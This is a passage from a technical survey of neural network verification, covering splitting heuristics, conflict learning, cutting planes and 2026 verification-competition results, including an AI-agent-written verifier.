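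In Marabou, the score depends on how many other neurons become stable. If a split stabilises *a* neurons in one part and *b* in the other, the score is *a*·*b*/(*a* + *b* + 1). Stabilising five in each part scores 2.3, while stabilising nine in one part and one in the other scores 0.8. The score doesn't depend on the property being verified. In the small network, either split stabilises the other neuron in exactly one part, so both score zero, although only one proves the property without a tighter input range. In α,β-CROWN, the score uses bounds instead of counts.

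With BaBSR as the faster rule, lookahead raised the number of instances Marabou solved on NAP, a benchmark about activation patterns, from 30 to 47 out of 235. Across all the Marabou benchmarks, the total rose only from 1,192 to 1,228 out of 2,355. With pseudo-impact in place of BaBSR, it rose from 1,174 to 1,201. Changing the depth setting from 5 to either 4 or 6 lowered the number solved on NAP from 47 to 36.

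Lookahead slowed one easy query from 0.2 seconds to 2.5, almost all of which was spent on simulations, but it sped up a hard one from 538 seconds to 66. In α,β-CROWN, lookahead solved 619 instances, compared with 617 for FSB. For true properties that needed splitting, it reduced the average time by 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the network.

### Skipping bounds on the way down

A verifier can also save time by not bounding every subproblem. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that bounds nearly always improve as a branch gets deeper. In α,β-CROWN's search trees, this held for 97 to 99.9 per cent of the steps from a subproblem to one of its parts. Finding the depth at which a branch is proved is therefore like searching an almost sorted list.

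Suppose a branch needs 20 splits. Ordinary branch and bound computes 21 bounds, including the one at the start. BMiner, a tool by Ren and colleagues, can instead test the branch after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 splits, then find 20 by repeatedly halving the interval between 16 and 32, which takes 11 bounds in total. A faster version extrapolates from earlier bounds. If the bound starts 10 short of the limit and is 6 short after five splits, it should reach the limit after about 12.5, so BMiner tests 13. The other side of each skipped split still needs its own search.

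BMiner has to choose several neurons at once to skip ahead. It takes the highest-scoring ones from an FSB-style ranking without updating the scores after each split, which means computing fewer bounds but making somewhat worse choices.

On 500 problems, the extrapolating version took 17 to 29 per cent less time on average than α,β-CROWN, depending on the network, and at worst 17 per cent more. It proved 373 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 364. The version without extrapolation saved only about 4 per cent. Most of the gain came from long branches, and trees with only short ones had little to skip. The experiments ran on eight-core processors, and Ren and colleagues leave graphics processors to future work. Skipping subproblems may save less time on graphics processors, where α,β-CROWN normally bounds thousands of them together.

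### A better choice, a tighter bound or more subproblems

A verifier can spend its time choosing splits, tightening bounds or processing more subproblems. Tight bounds don't make up for a poor splitting rule if they take too long to compute. Bunel and colleagues tested a verifier that always split the first unstable neuron it found but computed the tightest available bounds with a linear-program solver. It solved none of the simple digit-classifier properties within 100 seconds. BaBSR used looser bounds on the hidden layers and a better splitting rule, and it outperformed the mixed-integer solver on the same properties.

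Bounds can also be too loose. De Palma and colleagues kept BaBSR's splitting rule and changed only how they bounded the output. On the Base network, exact linear programs averaged 7,014 subproblems and 1,352 seconds. An approximate solver on a graphics processor averaged 166,478 subproblems but took only 809 seconds. Simple backward propagation, without multipliers to enforce the splits, averaged 725,628 subproblems and timed out on two-thirds of the properties. The linear programs ran on ordinary processors, so hardware accounts for part of their slower time.

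With FSB choosing the splits, recomputing the hidden neurons' bounds after every split took 385 seconds and 56,824 subproblems on the same network. Computing them only once, at the start, gave less precise bounds and required 97,219 subproblems, but took 329 seconds.

The best balance can change during a search, because splits tend to improve the bound less as the tree gets deeper. De Palma and colleagues therefore let the verifier switch to a slower, tighter bounding method when it's worth the extra time. Suppose recent splits have improved the bound by 0.02 on average, while the slower method would improve it by 0.1 but take four times as long. The verifier switches because 0.1 divided by 4 is 0.025, which is more than 0.02. Like query count estimation, this rule considers both the benefit and the time needed to get it. BaBSR and FSB estimate only the benefit, so they can choose a split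 that leads to slow subproblems.

### Do the gains carry over?

Most of these experiments change the splitting rule inside one verifier, so they measure the rule's effect in that verifier. The ranking of the rules can change with the network. In Marabou, pseudo-impact solved 405 queries on a digit classifier with two layers of 256 neurons, while BaBSR solved 370. On a classifier with 20 layers of 20 neurons, BaBSR solved 183 and pseudo-impact solved 130. On the ACAS Xu safety queries, pseudo-impact timed out 63 times and BaBSR 25 times.

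A better bounding method can also make the choice of neurons matter less. On the Deep network, FSB was seven times faster than BaBSR in 2021 but slightly slower in the later experiment by Li and colleagues. By then, α,β-CROWN could prove most of that network's properties with no more than one split, so a better rule for choosing neurons could help little.

The choice of test problems may also favour newer rules. The Base, Wide and Deep benchmark sets the allowed change to each image so that the problem has a chosen level of difficulty for BaBSR. This removes problems that are trivial or hopeless for every tool, but it also removes those on which BaBSR does unusually well.

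Of the four newer methods, only lookahead has results in two verifiers. Its gains in α,β-CROWN, where the baseline rule was already FSB, were modest but consistent. Swisa and Katz trained and tested their agents only on ACAS Xu networks, and list transfer to other networks and properties as future work. None of the four papers compares its method with any of the other three.

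## Can one refuted case rule out others, and can branches be joined again?

Ordinary branch and bound discards a subproblem once its bound has passed, without recording why it passed. The same reason may apply elsewhere in the tree, so a verifier that records it can skip other subproblems or bound them more tightly. This idea is called conflict learning, and it has long been used in SAT solvers, which search for true/false values that satisfy a logical formula.

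### Learning from a refuted case

Suppose a verifier has fixed the phases of some neurons and proved that this case contains no counterexample, either because no input produces those phases or because every input that does has an acceptable output. The combination of phases is then a conflict. The verifier can record it as a clause requiring at least one of these neurons to be in the other phase.

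In the small network, the impossible pattern is a conflict, and it gives the rule that if the first neuron is inactive, so is the second. A verifier that applies this rule never has to create the impossible subproblem.

A clause over k neurons excludes up to 2^(U − k) patterns among U unstable neurons. Each neuron that the verifier can drop from the clause doubles this number, so it helps to look for a smaller part of the combination that can be refuted on its own.

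Dropping neurons can even make up for a bad split. Suppose the verifier splits the small network on its second neuron first and keeps the old hidden bounds. The inactive part has a bound of 0.75, so the verifier also splits that part on the first neuron. With both neurons inactive, y is 0, which closes the case. Since y = h1 − 2·h2 and h2 is never negative, h1 = 0 is enough to keep y from exceeding 0, whatever the second neuron does. The verifier can therefore record that any counterexample must have the first neuron active, whereas recording both phases would exclude only the pattern it just checked. It then returns to the top of the tree, fixes the first neuron as active and gets a bound of 0.5, which completes the proof. This takes four bounds, compared with seven without conflict learning.

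In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) get the shorter conflict from the proof. Their tool combines Marabou with a SAT solver. When the linear constraints of a case contradict one another, the proof is a weighted sum of equations that uses particular variable bounds. PICID traces each bound to its origin. A bound from a split adds that split to the conflict, and a bound from the original query adds nothing. If the tool derived the bound along the way, PICID keeps tracing. In the example, the proof uses y > 0.6, h1 ≤ 0 and h2 ≥ 0, and only h1 ≤ 0 comes from a split.

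PICID also writes its proofs in a standard format, and an independent checker accepted more than 99 per cent of them. The tool gave one wrong answer in the experiments, and the proof for that answer marked the steps that could have caused the error.

### Clauses and bound propagation

NeuralSAT, described in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023), adds conflict learning to a bound-propagation verifier. The tool fixes the phase of a neuron chosen by FSB, then checks whether any clause now has only one neuron left that could satisfy it. If so, that neuron's phase follows without a split. The tool then uses linear programming and bound propagation to test whether the case can still contain a counterexample, which may also show that more neurons are stable. If the case cannot contain one, the tool traces these inferences back to the splits behind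 them, learns a clause and returns to an earlier split, sometimes several levels up.

NeuralSAT also restarts its search after 300 subproblems or 50 seconds. It discards the tree and splits in a different order, but keeps the clauses it has learned. On 60 hard properties of image classifiers, it proved 58 with up to three restarts and 38 without any. Both versions learned clauses, so the experiment measures only the value of restarting. α,β-CROWN, which didn't learn clauses at the time, proved all 60. Across five benchmarks, α,β-CROWN proved 452 properties and NeuralSAT proved 411, although NeuralSAT was an early prototype that its developers hadn't tuned for each benchmark.

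Duong and colleagues also point out that on a network with 62,464 neurons, the average clause contained 16, so it could exclude 2^62,448 patterns. That is only one in 65,536 of the conceivable patterns. Most of those are probably infeasible anyway, so the number excluded is a poor measure of the work saved.

### Turning clauses into linear inequalities

A clause forces a neuron's phase only after the search has fixed all the other neurons in the clause. A linear inequality can help earlier, because it also restricts neurons that are still relaxed. In the mixed-integer encoding, where z is 0 for an inactive neuron and 1 for an active one, the rule for the small network becomes z2 ≤ z1. Such an inequality can serve as a cutting plane, or cut.

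β-CROWN had no way to use cuts, since the variables z don't appear in its bounds. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, extended it to accept any linear inequality over the neurons' inputs, outputs and z variables. Their method, GCP-CROWN, gives every cut its own multiplier, which works like the β of a split neuron.

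GCP-CROWN gets its cuts from a mixed-integer solver, not from refuted cases. The solver runs on CPUs with its own branching switched off and derives cuts for the whole problem while the GPU keeps splitting. The table gives each network's average time and average number of branches over 100 properties.

| Network | β-CROWN | With the solver's cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 118 s, 208,018 | 4.1 s, 2,581 |
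| Wide | 78 s, 116,913 | 3.0 s, 2,095 |
| Deep | 5.7 s, 41 | 3.9 s, 111 |

A few properties account for most of the difference in time. β-CROWN timed out on three properties of the Base network. Each timeout counts as an hour, so those three contribute 108 seconds to its average of 118. Cuts helped by making the hardest properties solvable.

The solver also limits the method, because it returned no cuts before time ran out on image classifiers with tens of millions of parameters. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) therefore takes cuts from the search tree instead. In its method, BICCOS, each refuted case gives one inequality. The z variables of the case's active neurons, minus those of its inactive neurons, must total at most the number of active neurons minus one.

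Used as they stand, these cuts do nothing in the tree they came from. If the verifier refutes the case with both neurons of the small network inactive, the cut is z1 + z2 ≥ 1. Every other open part of the tree already has at least one of the two neurons fixed as active, so it satisfies the cut automatically. Dropping the second neuron gives z1 ≥ 1, which is much stronger. In the part where the second neuron is active, it lowers the bound from 0.75 to 0.5, and the property is proved. (The cut z2 ≤ z1, by contrast, leaves the original bound at 0.75, because the linear program's best point can have z1 = 0.75 and z2 = 0. Ruling out an impossible pattern doesn't necessarily tighten anything.)

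BICCOS tests whether a cut remains valid with fewer neurons. It keeps the neurons whose multipliers are above zero, ranks the others by how much the bound improved when the verifier split them, and drops the lower half. It then recomputes the bound, and if the case is still verified, the shorter cut is valid. BICCOS can also combine cuts. For example, if one cut rules out A being active while B is active, and another rules out A being active while B is inactive, then A can't be active at all.

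Cuts from shallow cases contain fewer neurons, so BICCOS explores the tree level by level. It can also grow several shallow trees with different splits before the main search, because a cut that is useless in its own tree may help in another.

The gains from BICCOS were uneven. It raised the number of verified properties from 119 to 125, out of at most 168 that could be verified, on a benchmark of image classifiers with 100 classes. On TinyImageNet, another image benchmark, the number rose from 135 to 140, out of at most 157. On one smaller colour-image classifier, the basic version reduced the average number of subproblems from 63,810 to 18,614. On another, the average rose from 1,566 to 26,609, perhaps because BICCOS verified more properties there and the additional ones were hard. Shortening the cuts took 3 to 20 seconds on hard problems and the extra trees took 2 to 10 seconds, so the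 method helps little when the time limit is very short.

BICCOS can also use the solver's cuts where the solver is fast enough. On a third classifier, where at most 65 per cent of the images could be verified, β-CROWN verified 47.5 per cent, GCP-CROWN 49 per cent, BICCOS alone 52 per cent, and the automatic combination of BICCOS and the solver's cuts 54.5 per cent.

### Keeping conflicts for the next query

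Users often run many similar queries on one network. For example, to find the largest safe change to an image, a tool may test one size after another. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reuses conflicts from one query in later ones.

Reusing a conflict from an earlier query is safe only if the later query is a refinement of the earlier one, meaning that its allowed inputs and forbidden outputs are subsets of the earlier ones. When outputs above 0.6 are forbidden for the small network, the verifier finds that any counterexample must have the first neuron active. This remains true if the limit rises to 0.7 or the input range shrinks to [−1, 0.5]. But if outputs above −0.1 were forbidden, every input with the first neuron inactive would be a counterexample, and the old conflict would make the verifier skip them all.

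Elsaleh and colleagues added the method to Marabou and tested it on three tasks:

- For 1,000 handwritten digits, they searched for the largest safe change by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. A query could use conflicts only from queries that allowed larger changes. The average time fell from 316 to 234 seconds, and the number of images solved rose from 160 to 185.
- For 491 queries about a spacecraft docking system, they divided the input region whenever a query timed out, and each part inherited the conflicts of the whole. The average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds.
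- For 70 traffic-sign images, they looked for a small set of pixels that guarantees the network's answer. The sets shrank faster, but their final size hardly changed, from 849 pixels to 844.

The tool inherited conflicts more often than it could use them. On the digits, it recorded about 107 conflicts per image, but inherited conflicts closed a subproblem or fixed a phase only about eight times. A few such uses near the top of a tree could still save a lot of work.

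### Looking for rules before the search

The methods described so far learn only from cases that the search refutes. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, look for rules before the search. They fix each unstable neuron first as active and then as inactive, and run a quick bounding pass each time. If the pass refutes the case, the neuron must have the other phase. If the bounds show that another neuron can now have only one phase, the verifier records the implication. In the small network, fixing the first neuron as inactive restricts x to [−1, 0], where the second is also inactive, so this test can find the rule without search.

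A SAT solver then checks each new subproblem against the collected rules. The verifier also uses the rules to shorten conflicts. For example, if "first neuron inactive" implies "second neuron inactive", the verifier can remove the second condition from any conflict that contains both. Shorter conflicts may permanently fix more neurons, and the verifier then repeats the tests.

Davis and Wu built this into Marabou with PICID and into α,β-CROWN with BICCOS, so the gains come on top of ordinary conflict learning.

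| Verifier and benchmark | Proved without lemmas | Proved with lemmas | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, ACAS Xu | 99 | 124 | 40 → 15 |
| Marabou, digit classifiers | 102 | 137 | 122 → 85 |
| Marabou, safeNLP | 242 | 266 | 238 → 235 |
| α,β-CROWN, CNN-A-Adv | 91 | 92 | 9 → 8 |
| α,β-CROWN, CNN-A-Mix | 88 | 90 | 18 → 16 |
| α,β-CROWN, CNN-B-Adv | 95 | 97 | 35 → 33 |
| α,β-CROWN, TinyImageNet | 131 | 135 | 26 → 22 |

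The improvement was much larger in Marabou than in α,β-CROWN, though the two verifiers were tested on different networks. On safeNLP, Marabou found fewer counterexamples with the lemmas (575) than without them (596), because the lemmas changed the order of the search. The initial tests took 19 per cent of the running time on the digit classifiers and at most 6 per cent elsewhere.

Checking against the rules closed only about 1 per cent of subproblems in Marabou. The tool shortened over 90 per cent of the conflicts it tried to shorten, which may have mattered more, but Davis and Wu don't report results with one part switched off at a time.

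### Conditions on values

These clauses and rules are all about phases. Kenneth McMillan's lazy annotation, published in 2010, does something similar for programs but records conditions on the values of variables. When symbolic execution finds that a path can't lead to an error, the tool labels each location along the path with a condition that is enough to prevent the error. If a later path reaches the same location and satisfies the condition, the tool drops that path.

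Suppose the property for the small network is the weaker y ≤ 1. On the path where the first neuron is inactive, h1 is 0, and the tool finds no violation. Since y can't exceed h1, having h1 ≤ 1 after the first if-statement is enough to guarantee the property. On the path where the first neuron is active, h1 = x, which is also at most 1, so the tool can drop that path without looking at the second neuron. A clause about phases couldn't rule it out, because the two paths disagree on the only phase fixed so far. If the property were y ≤ 0.6, the condition would be h1 ≤ 0.6, and the tool would still have to explore the active path.

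For future work, Davis and Wu suggest learning from linear constraints instead of phases. The cuts in GCP-CROWN can already involve neuron values, but they come from a solver, not from refuted cases.

### Joining branches again

Lazy annotation works because different paths reach the same program location, where their states can also merge. The two halves of a case split don't meet again further down the tree. Rejoining them restores the problem as it was before the split, so it is useful only if the verifier keeps information it derived from the halves.

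Davis and Wu join branches again by combining their bounds. After testing both phases of a neuron, they take the lower of the two lower bounds and the higher of the two upper bounds for every other neuron. Each input belongs to one of the two branches, so the combined bounds hold for all inputs, and they can be tighter than the bounds before the split.

The extended small network, with a third neuron h3 = ReLU(y − 0.6), shows the benefit of joining branches. Without a split, the best available bound is y ≤ 0.75, so the third neuron looks unstable. Splitting on the first neuron gives y ≤ 0 when that neuron is inactive and y ≤ 0.5 when it is active. After joining, y is at most 0.5 everywhere, so the third neuron must be inactive. The first neuron is unfixed again, but the verifier has one fewer unstable neuron. However, the joined bounds no longer record that y can't exceed 0 when the first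 neuron is inactive.

In Marabou, testing an average of 182 neurons on ACAS Xu gave 733 tighter bounds, while testing 105 on safeNLP gave only three. Joint relaxations such as k-ReLU also rejoin phases, but they keep linear relations between neurons as well as each neuron's separate bounds.

The reason to join sets is stronger when a network controls a physical system, because the number of sets can grow at every time step. If the analysis splits each set into three at every step, it has 59,049 sets after ten steps. Enclosing all of a step's output sets in a single set prevents this growth, but the extra points that the enclosure adds carry over into the next step.

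Suppose the small network is the controller and the next state is x − y. If the state starts in [−1, 1], it always stays there. The controller's outputs lie between 0 and 0.5. If the analysis keeps only this interval and discards which x produced each output, it computes a range of −1.5 to 1 for the next state. The lower bound falls by another 0.5 at each further step and reaches −6 after ten steps. Using the smallest convex set of pairs (x, y) that contains the three line segments avoids the error in the first step. This set also contains pairs the network never produces, such as x = 0 with y = 1/3, but none of them moves the next state outside [−1, 1].

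### Merging neurons instead of paths

Some verifiers merge neurons rather than branches. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz introduced a method in 2019 that replaces several neurons in a layer with one, choosing the weights so that the smaller network's output is never below the original's. If the smaller network stays under the limit, so does the original. If the smaller network exceeds the limit on an input where the original doesn't, the tool separates some of the merged neurons and tries again.

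For example, 2·ReLU(x) can replace ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5). It is never smaller, but at x = 1 it gives 2 instead of 1.5. The two neurons of the worked network can't merge like this because a larger h1 raises the output and a larger h2 lowers it.

The result is a smaller network with its own activation patterns, which a verifier still has to analyse. Conflict learning can help here too. Elsaleh and colleagues mention residual reasoning, a later method that keeps information from the merged network to speed up the proof after the tool separates some of its neurons.

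## Where between the two ends do verifiers do best?

The 2026 competition ran tools from nearly every point between pure merging and path enumeration on the same problems. Tools that mix the two did best overall, but on some kinds of problems a tool near one end did just as well.

### Instances, time limits and scores

An instance is one network with one property and one time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. The regular track consists of the benchmarks that at least half of the teams voted for. In 2026 it had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances. The time limits are short, at about two minutes for each ACAS Xu instance, 100 seconds for many image classifiers and 20 seconds for the sentence classifiers in safeNLP. Ladner and colleagues ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost, but each team could choose between a machine with a GPU and one with more CPUs.

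The organisers add up each tool's points on a benchmark and rescale them so that the best tool gets 100. A control benchmark with 12 instances therefore counts as much as safeNLP with 1,080. Speed does not affect the score as long as the tool meets the time limit.

Proofs and counterexamples earn the same points, but a tool can find a counterexample just by running the network on well-chosen inputs. The number of properties proved is therefore a better measure than the score of how well merging and splitting work.

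### Six tools along the range

SuperSimple, by Konstantin Kaulen, is a deliberately simple baseline that never splits. It searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradient, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if neither proves the property. nnenum is at the other end. It starts from path enumeration with star sets and uses merged sets to avoid some of the enumeration. The other four tools in the table combine merged bounds with branch and bound. PyRAT computes bounds with zonotopes, splitting the input on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. NeuralSAT adds conflict learning.

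| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Benchmarks with at least one answer | Wrong answers | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 24 | 1 | yes |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 24 | 0 | yes |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 22 | 94 | yes |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 24 | 0 | yes |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 12 | 58 | no |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 16 | 14 | no |

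SuperSimple found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but proved only 27 per cent as many properties, so the extra results from more elaborate tools are mostly proofs.

The totals exaggerate how far nnenum trails, because it gave no answers on half of the benchmarks. On the eight benchmarks where all six tools gave answers, α,β-CROWN proved 1,012 properties, Vibecheck 1,002, PyRAT 934, NeuralSAT 909, nnenum 585 and SuperSimple 427. The two tools nearest the ends, nnenum and SuperSimple, are still well behind, but they were also the only two that ran without a graphics processor.

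The count of wrong answers includes counterexamples that failed the organisers' check, so a wrong answer isn't necessarily a false proof. NeuralSAT made 86 of its 94 errors on safeNLP. Those errors and its 573 accepted counterexamples add up to 659, close to the 662 false properties the leading tools found there, so the errors may well have been rejected counterexamples. The errors reduced NeuralSAT's safeNLP score to zero. If it had given no answer in those cases, it would have finished about one point ahead of PyRAT, in third place instead of fourth.

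The 2025 competition had fewer tools and benchmarks but a similar ranking. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, α,β-CROWN came first, followed by NeuralSAT, PyRAT and CORA, a zonotope tool that splits both inputs and neurons. The star-set tools NNV and nnenum came fifth and sixth. PyRAT ran without a graphics processor in 2025 and with one in 2026, so its results from the two years aren't directly comparable.

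The results for individual benchmarks are more informative than the totals. This table gives the number of properties each tool proved, with a dash where a tool has no listed result.

| Benchmark | Inputs | SuperSimple | nnenum | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | Vibecheck | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 54 | 139 | 139 | 139 | 139 | 139 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | – | 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
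| safeNLP | 30 | 161 | 262 | 387 | 390 | 418 | 418 |
| 3-SAT formulas | 2–100 | 31 | 3 | 39 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Malware images | about 4,000 | 120 | 79 | 118 | 120 | 121 | 121 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 3,072 | 0 | – | 88 | 104 | 125 | 127 |
| TinyImageNet images | 9,408 | 0 | – | 75 | 100 | 139 | 139 |
| Certified training | thousands | 0 | – | 6 | 16 | 22 | 27 |

### Few inputs

On ACAS Xu, nnenum and the four mixed tools all proved the same number of properties. SuperSimple proved 54, close to the 68 of 180 instances that the single star set proved in 2020. Merging alone is not enough to verify these networks, but either kind of splitting is.

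The tools differ more in running time than in score. The first 45 instances appear to be property 1, whose limit is far above anything the networks produce. PyRAT proved each of them in one to three seconds, while nnenum took between one and 78 seconds on each. SuperSimple proved none, so its merged bounds were apparently too loose even for that limit.

With so few inputs, even crude bounds work fairly well if the tool can split the input box. Agate, an unfinished tool by David Shriver, does this using only interval bounds. It finished last because a bug spoiled its counterexamples, but it proved 85 ACAS Xu properties, well ahead of SuperSimple, which has much tighter bounds. On safeNLP, with 30 inputs, Agate proved 162 properties and SuperSimple 161. On the malware images, with about 4,000 inputs, Agate proved none and SuperSimple 120. Agate's unfinished state may explain some of this, but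 the results fit the earlier finding that input splitting becomes less useful as the number of inputs grows.

Enumeration can fail even when a network has few inputs. The two-level lattice networks have two inputs, but the larger ones have millions of parameters, and nnenum proved 3 of the 20 properties that the mixed tools proved. On the lsnc benchmark, which has six inputs and a time limit of less than half a minute per instance, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 68 true properties, and no other tool proved any. Clipping removed 96 per cent of α,β-CROWN's subproblems on this kind of control problem.

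Conversely, a network can have many inputs and still suit enumeration if most of them stay fixed. The networks in one Collins Aerospace benchmark predict the remaining life of aircraft parts from 400 to 800 measurements. The benchmark's robustness properties let only 2 to 16 of these measurements vary, and nnenum proved all 45 true properties in the benchmark, as did the four mixed tools.

### Image classifiers

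SuperSimple's zeros on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are weak evidence about merging. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed both benchmarks, made them harder by removing every image that plain CROWN could already verify. The benchmarks therefore measure what a verifier can add to a fast merged bound. Using branch and bound, α,β-CROWN proved 127 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties and found counterexamples to another 33.

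On the malware images, SuperSimple proved all but one of the properties that α,β-CROWN proved. It also came close on the CORA team's benchmark of fully connected image classifiers, where the time limit averages 30 seconds. Of the 180 instances, SuperSimple proved 21 and the best tools proved 25. The best tools also found counterexamples for 127, leaving 28 that none of them decided. Some of these problems were easy enough for merging alone, others were too hard for splitting to settle within the time limit, and only a few were in between.

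Ladner and colleagues include one benchmark, Relusplitter, that directly makes merging harder. It rewrites a network to compute the same function with more unstable neurons, which loosens the relaxation without changing the property. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved 96 properties on it, NeuralSAT 84, PyRAT 70 and SuperSimple 28. These counts combine original and rewritten networks, so they don't show how much the rewriting hurt each tool's results.

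### Networks that encode formulas

The sat_relu benchmark consists of 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, each written as a network with one hidden layer. For an unsatisfiable formula, a tool has to prove that no input of zeros and ones satisfies every clause.

Merging single neurons can't do this, assuming the benchmark uses the gadgets from the hardness proof, as its neuron counts suggest. If every variable is set to 0.5, the three literals of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as satisfied. The check that each variable is 0 or 1 should reject 0.5, because it requires the outputs of two ReLUs to sum to 0.5, and both output 0 there. But the triangle relaxation allows each ReLU to output 0.25, so the check passes. The relaxation of every formula therefore contains this false counterexample.

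Splitting one of these two ReLUs makes the check exact for that variable, forcing it to be 0 in the branch where it is at most 0.5 and 1 in the branch where it is at least 0.5. Each split therefore sets one variable to true or false, as a SAT solver would, and the merged bounds cover the variables not yet set.

α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT, CORA and the branch-and-bound tool Bright each proved all 50 true properties. Path enumeration did badly: nnenum proved 3 and NNV none. Conflict learning ought to suit such formulas, but since tools without it also reached 50, the benchmark doesn't show whether it helped NeuralSAT.

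The 31 proofs credited to SuperSimple are suspicious, because a correct calculation with separate triangles shouldn't produce any. SuperSimple also made all 14 of its errors on this benchmark. A likely explanation is that it wrongly treated many formulas as settled and happened to be right about the unsatisfiable ones.

### Networks from certified training

Certified training makes relaxations tighter, yet some of the hardest problems in the competition come from networks trained this way. Before the competition, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of six such classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 properties, or 5 per cent.

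| Images and allowed change per pixel | Network | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 28.4% | 4.0% |

So many properties time out that it is unclear which network is more robust. At the smaller perturbation on CIFAR-10, the standard network seems more robust than the wide one, at 66.0 per cent against 60.3. If every property that timed out were true, the figures would be 72.6 and 74.6 per cent, and the wide network would be more robust. Kaulen concludes that complete verification is becoming a major bottleneck for research on certified training.

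The competition used 60 of these properties, chosen to cover a wide range of difficulty. α,β-CROWN had already timed out on 18 of them at 1,000 seconds, and the competition's time limit averaged only six minutes. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and SuperSimple each found 11 counterexamples. α,β-CROWN also proved 27 properties and Vibecheck proved 22, but SuperSimple proved none. The selection was deliberately hard, and about 95 per cent of the original 60,000 properties did get an answer, so these results don't contradict the finding that certified training helps merging on average.

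### A verifier written by an AI agent

Vibecheck's score was within 3 per cent of α,β-CROWN's, and the two tools proved the same number of properties on 17 of the 24 benchmarks. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe, who also entered nnenum, describe Vibecheck as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote the code from their instructions. They used the coding agent Claude Code, mostly with Opus 4.8, over two months.

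The tool combines most of the methods in this field. It computes bounds by linear propagation with adjustable slopes, as α-CROWN does, and also uses zonotopes, star sets and mixed-integer solving. A branch-and-bound solver that runs on the GPU does the splitting. The developers call this solver "maybe new" but don't explain in their competition entry how it differs from existing ones.

On the 12 benchmarks where nnenum gave answers, Vibecheck proved 1,168 properties and nnenum 683. Both tools include star sets, so the difference must come from something else, such as better bounds, the other solvers or the graphics processor. The developers don't report which method solved which instance, so the results don't show which of Vibecheck's methods matter. Vibecheck's second place shows that an AI agent can quickly assemble a strong combination of known methods. At least 15 of the 24 benchmarks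 date from 2024 or earlier, so there were plenty of public problems to test the code on during development.

### Verdicts without proofs

The competition checks counterexamples by running the network, but it doesn't check proofs. A tool that answers "the property holds" gets the points unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

SobolBox samples inputs, looks for the most extreme outputs, and answers that the property holds if none of them is forbidden. Its developer, Sarthak Das, acknowledges that these answers are unsound. SobolBox still received credit for 204 true properties, including 115 on ACAS Xu, and full marks on two benchmarks. NNV's entry includes its probabilistic mode, so some of its 1,028 "proved" properties may also lack a proof.

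A verifier's total can be hard to interpret even when no errors have been found in it. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck 111. ACT may have handled these networks better, or it may have made mistakes that no counterexample exposed. The benchmark's designers had removed the properties that a strong attack could falsify, and they warn that the remaining ones may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT gave seven wrong answers on another benchmark.

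Rounding can cause false proofs too. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* reports preliminary experiments in which several leading verifiers gave unsound results, and attributes the risk to rounding errors that build up. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

### Too many differences at once

α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple come closest to a direct test of splitting. Both use the same bound-propagation library and both optimise slopes with α-CROWN. But α,β-CROWN also has cutting planes, clipping, a mixed-integer solver and a graphics processor, and its team can choose settings for each benchmark. The difference between 1,982 and 544 proved properties is the combined effect of all of these.

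The same problem arises when comparing mixed tools with each other. The published results give each tool's verdict and running time, but not how many splits it made or how many activation patterns each subproblem covered. A tool that proved a property after two splits and one that needed two million both count as mixed. The results show that some splitting usually beats none within these time limits, but not how much splitting is best.

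The choice of problems also affects the results. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, and it filtered three of them (CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the vision transformers) to exclude properties that plain CROWN or a similar method could prove. Easier problems would make pure merging look better, and small control networks would help enumeration.

A ranking also doesn't show when tools solve different problems. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* found that the best verifiers complement one another more than any one of them dominates. In the 2022 competition, nnenum and PeregriNN both did well on fully connected networks, but each solved many instances that the other didn't.
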